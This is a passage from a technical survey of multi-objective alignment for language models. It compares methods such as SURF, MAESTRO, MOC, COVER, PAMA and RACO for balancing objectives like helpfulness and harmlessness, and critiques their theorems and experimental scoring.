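where the front plots the penalised values J₁ and J₂. The variance is large when the optimal policy splits its probability between responses that favour different objectives, and small when one response dominates. In the running example at β = 0.1, consider the half of the front between equal weights and helpfulness alone. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.8, past the point where A overtakes C, covers 46% of its length. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 covers only 4%, and from 0.9 to 1 only 5%.

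Adding up the speed gives the distance along the front, so the developer can choose weights that divide this distance equally. In the example, seven evenly spaced trade-offs need helpfulness weights of about 0, 0.21, 0.28, 0.5, 0.72, 0.79 and 1.

Developers have no such formula to evaluate in advance for real language models, so the SURF algorithm estimates the distances during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains a model briefly for each. It then measures the gaps between neighbouring models' scores, uses those gaps to choose better weights, and continues training the same models with the new weights.

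For two objectives, Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated distances shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps. They assume that a change of variables makes the objectives strongly convex, that the optimum always moves, and moves smoothly, as the weight changes, and that each round of training reduces the distance to the optimum by a guaranteed factor. An idealised policy with a KL penalty can meet the convexity condition, but a network with a fixed number of parameters may not.

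In a test on summaries with six versions of a half-billion-parameter model, SURF gave gaps with a standard deviation of 0.30 relative to their mean, compared with 0.65 for evenly spaced weights and the same amount of training. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03. The ratio of the longest gap to the shortest fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but the new ratio is very uncertain because its standard deviation across batches of test prompts was 5.4. In a simulated task that trades fishing against gathering wood, SURF made the gaps far more even with practically no change in hypervolume.

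Spacing models evenly is a different goal from keeping the loss small for every weighting. In the running example, SURF would put four of its seven models near the ties, where even the three-model set loses at most 0.07. Those four models are of little use to people who know their weights, but they help people who would rather look at several behaviours and pick one, because they fill large gaps between the options.

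### One model that takes the weighting as an input

A *preference-conditioned* model replaces the set of models with one network that takes the weighting as part of its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the algorithm draws a random weighting for each prompt, adds it to the text and rewards the response by the weighted sum of its scores on the objectives. After training, the user can change the balance by editing the numbers in the prompt.

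*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model, MO-ODPO, on pairs of its own responses. Reward models score both responses, and the ordinary DPO loss treats the one with the higher weighted sum as preferred. In tests on dialogue and summaries with Google's PaLM 2 models, MO-ODPO's front was better everywhere than those of three of the four alternatives. The fourth, which averaged the parameters of specialists trained with online DPO, scored higher on the individual objectives but offered worse compromises between them.

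The labels depend only on which weighted sum is higher, so the best response wins every comparison it appears in and the loss has no minimum. With enough training, the model would move towards always giving the best response, regardless of the penalty strength β. So the theoretical target is not π_w, and how far the model moves from the reference policy depends partly on when training stops.

The choice of training weightings also matters. Gupta and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls whether most draws are near the extremes or near equal weights. With mostly extreme weightings, their dialogue model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. With mostly balanced weightings, their summarization model made nearly the same trade-off whatever the user asked for. Lee and colleagues couldn't get a well-spread front from MO-ODPO when they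 retrained it on Llama 2 with low-rank adapters, and they suspect its success depends on how steerable the original model already is.

In practice, the distribution of sampled weightings matters because the network uses the same parameters for all of them, so improving its answers for some weightings can make others worse. Suppose 10% of the sampled weightings are hard to optimise for. A change that raises the value by 0.1 for the other 90% and lowers it by 0.1 for the hard ones still raises the average by 0.08. The distribution wouldn't matter if the network could learn a separate policy for each weighting, because maximising the average over any distribution that covers them all would then make it optimal for almost every one.

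### Training against the worst-served weightings

Lee and colleagues respond with MAESTRO, a method in which an adversary repeatedly shifts the distribution of weightings towards those where the current model gets low rewards. The model then trains on weightings drawn from the shifted distribution. Their comparison used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and eleven test weightings per pair of objectives. The table gives weighted rewards, averaged over five seeds.

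| Method | Dialogue, lowest | Dialogue, average | Summaries, lowest | Summaries, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.32 | −0.28 | 0.60 |
| Averaging specialists trained on mixed rewards | 0.41 | 1.12 | −0.18 | 0.65 |
| Panacea, which sets the weighting inside an adapter | 0.32 | 0.77 | −0.62 | 0.67 |
| Averaging single-objective specialists | 0.29 | 0.98 | −0.27 | 0.33 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.24 | 0.33 |

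The dialogue objectives are harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO also led clearly on humour and helpfulness, but not on summaries, where the two reward models conflict less. Training for the harmlessness and helpfulness test took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when other reward models, which none of the methods had trained on, scored the same responses. Among fixed distributions, the best one for harmlessness and helpfulness was the worst for humour and helpfulness, which supports adapting the distribution.

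However, the worst-case goal doesn't distinguish between a weighting whose reward is low because of poor training and one where no model could do better. In the running example without a penalty, the best achievable weighted reward is 0.5 at equal weights and 1 for a single objective. A model that ignored the weighting and always gave C would earn 0.5 for everyone. Because no model can raise the minimum above 0.5, this model would be optimal for the worst-case goal, even though users who want only helpfulness would get half of what is possible. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can be optimal in the worst case without being Pareto optimal for every weighting. Their adversary always draws a spread of weightings, which works against this kind of collapse, and the high average on dialogue suggests that it didn't happen there. Targeting the value gap would remove this problem, but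 it requires knowing the best achievable value for each weighting.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the goal in another way. Its method, MOC, maximises the weighted sum but penalises average rewards that are far from the weights. A user who enters 0.7 and 0.3 is also asking for average rewards near those values. In the running example without a KL penalty, always giving C is optimal for those weights and earns 0.5. Giving A 16% of the time produces the achievable averages closest to the weights, 0.58 and 0.26, but lowers the weighted sum to 0.484. The loss is small here, but the target depends on where each reward's scale starts.

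MOC makes it easier to predict how the model will respond to a change in the weights. In tests with Llama 2, the ranking of the trade-offs always matched the ranking of the weights, as it did for separately trained models. MOC's hypervolume was 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for the separate models, and 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.0. However, He and colleagues tested MOC on eleven weightings but trained separate models for only five, and extra points can raise the hypervolume but never lower it.

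### Guarantees and tests

Portfolios guarantee a limit on the loss for every weighting, provided that each model is nearly optimal for its own. SURF's theorem covers the spacing of two-objective trade-offs and does not bound a user's loss. For preference-conditioned models, Lee and colleagues prove that a network within some distance of the best value at every weighting is also within that distance of the best possible worst case. But this assumes the network is close to the best value at every weighting, which is what a developer would want to establish. Gupta and colleagues accept that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but do not guarantee it.

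A portfolio is also easier to test. Measuring each model's average rewards and divergence once covers all users. Testing a conditioned model at eleven weightings doesn't limit how it might behave at the weightings in between, since any change in the prompt can change its behaviour. He and colleagues tested MOC on four random sets of weightings it hadn't trained on and saw no obvious decline, which is encouraging but covers only those weightings.

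A developer can get some of both advantages by letting users choose only from weightings that have passed testing. A conditioned model with a fixed prefix is an ordinary policy, so eleven approved prefixes make a portfolio of eleven policies stored in one network. If each policy is within η of the optimum for its own weighting, then by the covering argument no user loses more than 0.1B + η. But η is usually unknown. Kim and colleagues treat the best result that their training procedure can reach as the optimum, so their measured losses leave out any shortfall in the training.

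## Does training on the right weighted sum reach its optimum in practice?

Even with the right weights and accurate rewards, training may not find the optimal policy. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied runs in which some objectives kept improving while another got worse, which they call *cross-objective interference*. Such a decline may mean that training missed the optimum, but it can also happen when training reaches it, because the policy that maximizes the weighted sum may do worse on one objective than the starting model.

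### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang analyse one idealised training step. The new policy maximises the average weighted sum minus a KL penalty for moving away from the *current* policy π, with a penalty strength of 1/η, where η is the step size. This is the usual penalised problem with π as the reference policy, so for small η the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^+(y)\;\approx\;\pi(y)\Big[1+\eta\big(R_w(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_w]\big)\Big].$$

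Multiplying by the reward r_i(y) and adding over responses gives the covariance law:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r_i,R_w)+O(\eta^2).$$

An objective therefore improves, to first order, if the responses with a higher weighted sum also tend to score higher on that objective, among the responses the model currently gives. With many prompts, the covariance is an average over prompts. It splits into two parts:

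$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,R_w)=w_i\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j).$$

The first part is never negative, so an objective gets worse only if it conflicts with the others and its own weight or variance is too small to compensate. The covariances multiplied by their weights add up to the variance of R_w, so an ideal small step raises the weighted sum even when it lowers one of the objectives.

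Lu and Jiang's simplest example has two responses, one that is better on objective i and another that has the higher weighted sum. Each step raises the log-odds of the second response by η times its lead in the weighted sum, so its probability tends to 1 and objective i falls at every step.

In the running example, suppose the model gives only A and C, each half the time, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for C, and its covariance with harmlessness is −0.0375. With η = 1, ten steps raise the probability of A to 73% and lower average harmlessness from −0.25 to −0.60. This drop is the correct result for these weights, because A has the higher weighted sum. A developer who dislikes it needs different weights, since a better training algorithm would only reach the same result faster.

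A decline can also be temporary. After n ideal steps from the reference policy, the policy is the penalised optimum for β = 1/(nη), so training passes through the optima for weaker and weaker penalties. With all three responses and a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, C has the highest weighted sum, but average harmlessness falls from 0.17 to −0.10 at nη = 3 before rising to 0.32 at nη = 20 and eventually 0.5. This happens because training quickly lowers the probability of B, which is harmless but unhelpful, and raises the probability of C relative to A more slowly.

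### Conditions for reaching the optimum

Ideal steps eventually reach the best response, but a real algorithm learns only from the responses it samples. If C had a probability of 0.001 and the algorithm sampled eight responses to each prompt, 99.2% of the groups of eight would not include C, so they would provide no direct evidence in its favour.

Lu and Jiang look for conditions under which training can't stall. Let V be the average weighted sum on one prompt and V* its highest possible value. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* requires a positive number μ such that

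$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,(V^*-V).$$

The gradient can then be zero only at the optimum. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Weighted sums lie between −B and B, and one response y* is strictly the best.
- Until the policy is optimal, no next token has a probability above 1 − ε.
- The contributions of a response's tokens to the gradient point in similar directions, with a cosine of at least c > 0.

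If y* currently has probability p*, the theorem gives

$$\mu=\frac{1}{2B}\Big(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,R_w(y^*)\,\gamma-2B\sigma_{\max}\Big),\qquad \gamma\approx\sigma_{\min}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{cL},$$

where L is the number of tokens, and σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the matrix that describes how the logits respond to the parameters. Lu and Jiang conclude that training should work better when the model already gives the best response fairly often, that response has a high score, and the network responds evenly to changes in its parameters. This could explain why the same method works on one model and fails on another.

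Under these assumptions, μ is always negative. The second assumption limits p* to at most (1 − ε)^L, so the odds p*/(1 − p*) are at most 1/(Lε). The first term in the brackets is then at most about Bσ_min/√L, which is smaller than 2Bσ_max. The inequality is trivially true when μ is negative, so the theorem doesn't show that training reaches the optimum for any model. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. The three factors may still matter, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

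### Nine ways of combining rewards

Lu and Jiang trained nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared nine rules for combining objectives. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than both the noise and 15% of its range while another improved. On maths problems, the objectives were accuracy, clarity and conciseness.

With a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the objectives interfered with each other in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, and accuracy was always the one harmed. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. Larger models also had this problem. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but on Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while the answers also became shorter. The gradients of the objectives rarely pointed in opposite directions, so the usual test for conflict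 would not have detected the interference.

Adding the other two objectives lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A control run trained on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, while the joint run, trained on all three objectives, ended at 0.359. But the joint run had the higher average score under the equal weights used in training, at 0.77 compared with 0.68 for the accuracy run.

IFEval, a test of following instructions, provides better evidence of a shortfall. The objectives were the share of checkable instructions that a response follows, helpfulness (measured by word count, up to 150 words) and conciseness. The last column is the average of the other three.

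| Training | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Fixed weights 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Fixed weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Dynamic weighting | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| COVER | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Floors with multipliers | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
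| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| PAMA | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| GradNorm | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| FAMO | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

(GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO balance the objectives' gradients or rates of progress. COVER is Lu and Jiang's own method, which they tested alongside the nine rules.)

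Training with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 gave a higher equal-weight average than training with equal weights. If the rewards were fixed, this would mean that equal-weight training missed its own optimum by at least 0.08. But the conciseness reward wasn't fixed. A response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average of that run's earlier responses, so the standard is easier to meet in a run whose responses grow longer. Scoring both runs on a common standard would cancel the unequal-weight run's lead if it lowered that run's conciseness score by about 0.25, which is possible.

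No rule beat the plain weighted sum in every setting. On IFEval, only equal weights, dynamic weighting and COVER kept all three scores above 0.69. On Qwen3-1.7B, the plain weighted sum was the only rule that showed interference, with accuracy falling 0.20 from its peak. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy fell by 0.14, but MGDA's fell by 0.42.

The covariance law had mixed success in predicting these changes. On school maths problems, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90, and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off. On programming problems, however, the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 even though its average covariance was positive and almost no prompt had a negative one. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law covering only a single step. But if the covariance stayed positive during the decline, repeated ideal steps would have raised the pass rate, so the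 cause is probably something the ideal step leaves out, such as updates for one prompt changing the answers to others.

### Adjusting the weights during training

COVER raises an objective's weight when the covariance between its reward and the training signal falls below a target. With a high target for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435 and conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. Under the original equal weights, conciseness lost more than accuracy gained, so the weighted sum fell unless clarity improved enough to make up the difference. COVER also failed to prevent a collapse in summarisation, where summaries shrank to about four tokens.

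Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two earlier methods. The first keeps the user's weights. After each step it measures ΔH, the amount by which the newest model enlarges the hypervolume of the best trade-offs so far, and multiplies the next batch of rewards by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔH). GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which cancels any factor shared by the whole batch, so the method should make almost no difference under GRPO. The changes in accuracy there, between −0.007 and +0.018, are probably chance variation between runs.

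The second method needs no weights from the user. If g_i is the gradient of objective i, each step updates the weights by

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\exp\Big(\tau\,g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k\Big)$$

and rescales them to add up to one, where τ controls the speed. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. On maths problems with Qwen3-8B, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing. Under GRPO, accuracy averaged 0.836 with 650 tokens per answer, while the best fixed weights for accuracy gave 0.836 with 831 tokens. With another algorithm, REINFORCE, accuracy was 0.802 against 0.764.

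The accompanying theorem bounds the ratio between any two weights if the update speeds add up to a finite total. This stops a weight from collapsing to zero but guarantees nothing about the policy. If the weights settle, the training target is the optimum for the weights the algorithm set. That may suit a developer with no weighting in mind, but not a user who has one. The gains also vary by model. Lu and colleagues found little improvement on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate. In the later tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, dynamic and fixed weights both ended with an accuracy of 0.36.

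### Directions that improve every objective

Suppose the gradients of two objectives are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Training on a weighted sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 moves the model along (0.84, 0.08), which improves the first objective but harms the second at a rate of 0.44. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) follows the shortest weighted average of the gradients, here (0.2, 0.4), which improves both at a rate of 0.2. If the shortest average has length zero, no direction improves all the objectives at once, and MGDA stops at what is called a *Pareto stationary* point.

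MGDA is guaranteed to reach a Pareto stationary point, but that point may not be the best one for the user's weights. If training in the running example starts from the optimum for helpfulness alone at β = 0.1, the gradient of penalised helpfulness is already zero, so MGDA stops at once. With equal weights, the model's score is then 0.49 below the best achievable value. A stationary point may also not be Pareto optimal. Without a penalty, a model that almost always gives the off-topic reply X gets almost no gradient from either reward, although reply C would score 0.5 more on both.

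MGDA also needs a separate gradient for each objective, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, which avoids this by working with *advantages*. These measure how much better a response scored than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then combines all the advantages using the weights that make the total smallest. For a single response, this total is the smallest advantage, so training reinforces only responses that score better than expected on every objective. In the running example that means C, which PAMA finds without being given any weights.

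Applied this way, the rule can also stop too early. Suppose three equally likely responses score (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (0, 0). None is above average on both objectives, so training gets no signal. Yet moving probability from the third response equally to the other two would raise both averages, so the policy isn't Pareto stationary. PAMA's convergence theorem doesn't account for this case because it represents the policy as a single probability and leaves out the average over responses.

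He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, rewarding long responses that were also positive, funny or harmless. PAMA did better than fixed weights and an approximate version of MGDA. But Lu and colleagues, who had to write their own version of the code, found that PAMA reached an accuracy of only 0.36 in maths tests with over 1,900 tokens per answer, while fixed weights reached 0.83 with about 700. This may be because a model trained with PAMA learns nothing from a correct answer that is longer than average.

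*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's weights. Its method, RACO, computes a DPO loss for each objective, takes the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀, and adds a correction of length c‖g₀‖, with c below 1, in a direction that helps the worst-served objective. In the example with two gradients, a correction with c = 0.4 cuts the harm to the second objective from 0.44 to 0.10. RACO also limits each objective's share of the correction to its user weight, because without this limit the method tended to favour objectives the user cared less about.

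The correction is always shorter than g₀, so it can't cancel g₀. Chen and colleagues prove that training can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. This guarantee respects the weights, but a point with zero gradient may not have the lowest loss. Even the lowest loss may not give the optimum for the weighted sum of rewards, because minimizing a weighted sum of DPO losses amounts to fitting a pooled reward, as with PARM. Ordinary training on the same weighted loss also stops only where this gradient is zero, so any advantage for RACO must come from reaching a better such point or from where each method was when training ended.

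GAPO (2025) also combines separate gradients, which requires one backward pass through the network per objective. Lu and Jiang mention GAPO but didn't test it.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO (2026), which Lu and Jiang also describe without testing, changes the order of two operations in GRPO. Instead of adding the rewards and normalising the total, it normalises the advantages for each reward and then adds them. The covariance law shows what this can achieve. With two equally weighted objectives whose rewards have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ on a prompt,

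$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(r_1,\ \frac{r_1}{\sigma_1}+\frac{r_2}{\sigma_2}\Big)=\sigma_1(1+\rho)\;\ge\;0.$$

So, to first order, an ideal small step never harms either objective. With the plain sum r₁ + r₂, the covariance between r₁ and the sum is σ₁(σ₁ + ρσ₂), which is negative if σ₁ = 0.1, σ₂ = 1 and ρ = −0.5. The guarantee doesn't hold for three objectives, because one may conflict with both of the others.

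Dividing by the spread changes the weighting, as it does with separately trained GRPO specialists. Here the spread varies between prompts and during training, so the effective weights vary too, and training no longer follows the weighted sum the developer chose.

### How the experiments score trade-offs

RACO's fronts contain one model per weighting, whereas those for dynamic weighting contain the undominated checkpoints from a single training run. The scores reported for dynamic weighting are averages over these checkpoints, and such an average can fall even when the front improves. For example, adding a checkpoint that scores (0.9, 0.3) to a front that contains only (0.8, 0.8) gives the developer another option, but it raises the first average only to 0.85 and lowers the second to 0.55. Picking the best of many checkpoints also favors those that scored well by chance, particularly if the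 selection and the final scores use the same test prompts.

Hypervolume has a different weakness, since the ranking of two methods can depend on the point from which the area is measured. The front with points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) covers 0.45 when measured from (0, 0), more than the 0.36 covered by the single point (0.6, 0.6). When measured from (0.2, 0.2), the front covers 0.13, less than the 0.16 covered by the single point.

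The scores come from rules, learned reward models or judge models. Lu and Jiang mostly used rules, to avoid the errors of learned rewards, but their rules are crude. A response can earn full marks for helpfulness just by containing 150 words, so their results are better evidence about optimisation than about answer quality. Learned reward models cover more of what people want, but a model can score well by exploiting their errors.

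For one summarization task, Chen and colleagues scored models by how much more probability they gave to the preferred of two existing texts. This score is weak evidence of what the models would write themselves. On safety, they had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's responses with those of two other methods, on four models and at three weightings. RACO won more than half the time in 18 of 24 comparisons. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 5.5 points, and only nine of the win rates are more than two standard errors above 50%. They also told GPT-5.1 to put harmlessness first, even when it compared models trained with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness.

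A more direct test would compute J_w, including the KL penalty, for each weighting w and every model the developer has trained. If a model trained for another weighting scores higher than the model trained for w, training for w fell short of the optimum by at least the difference. The shortfall could be larger, because all the models may have missed the optimum.
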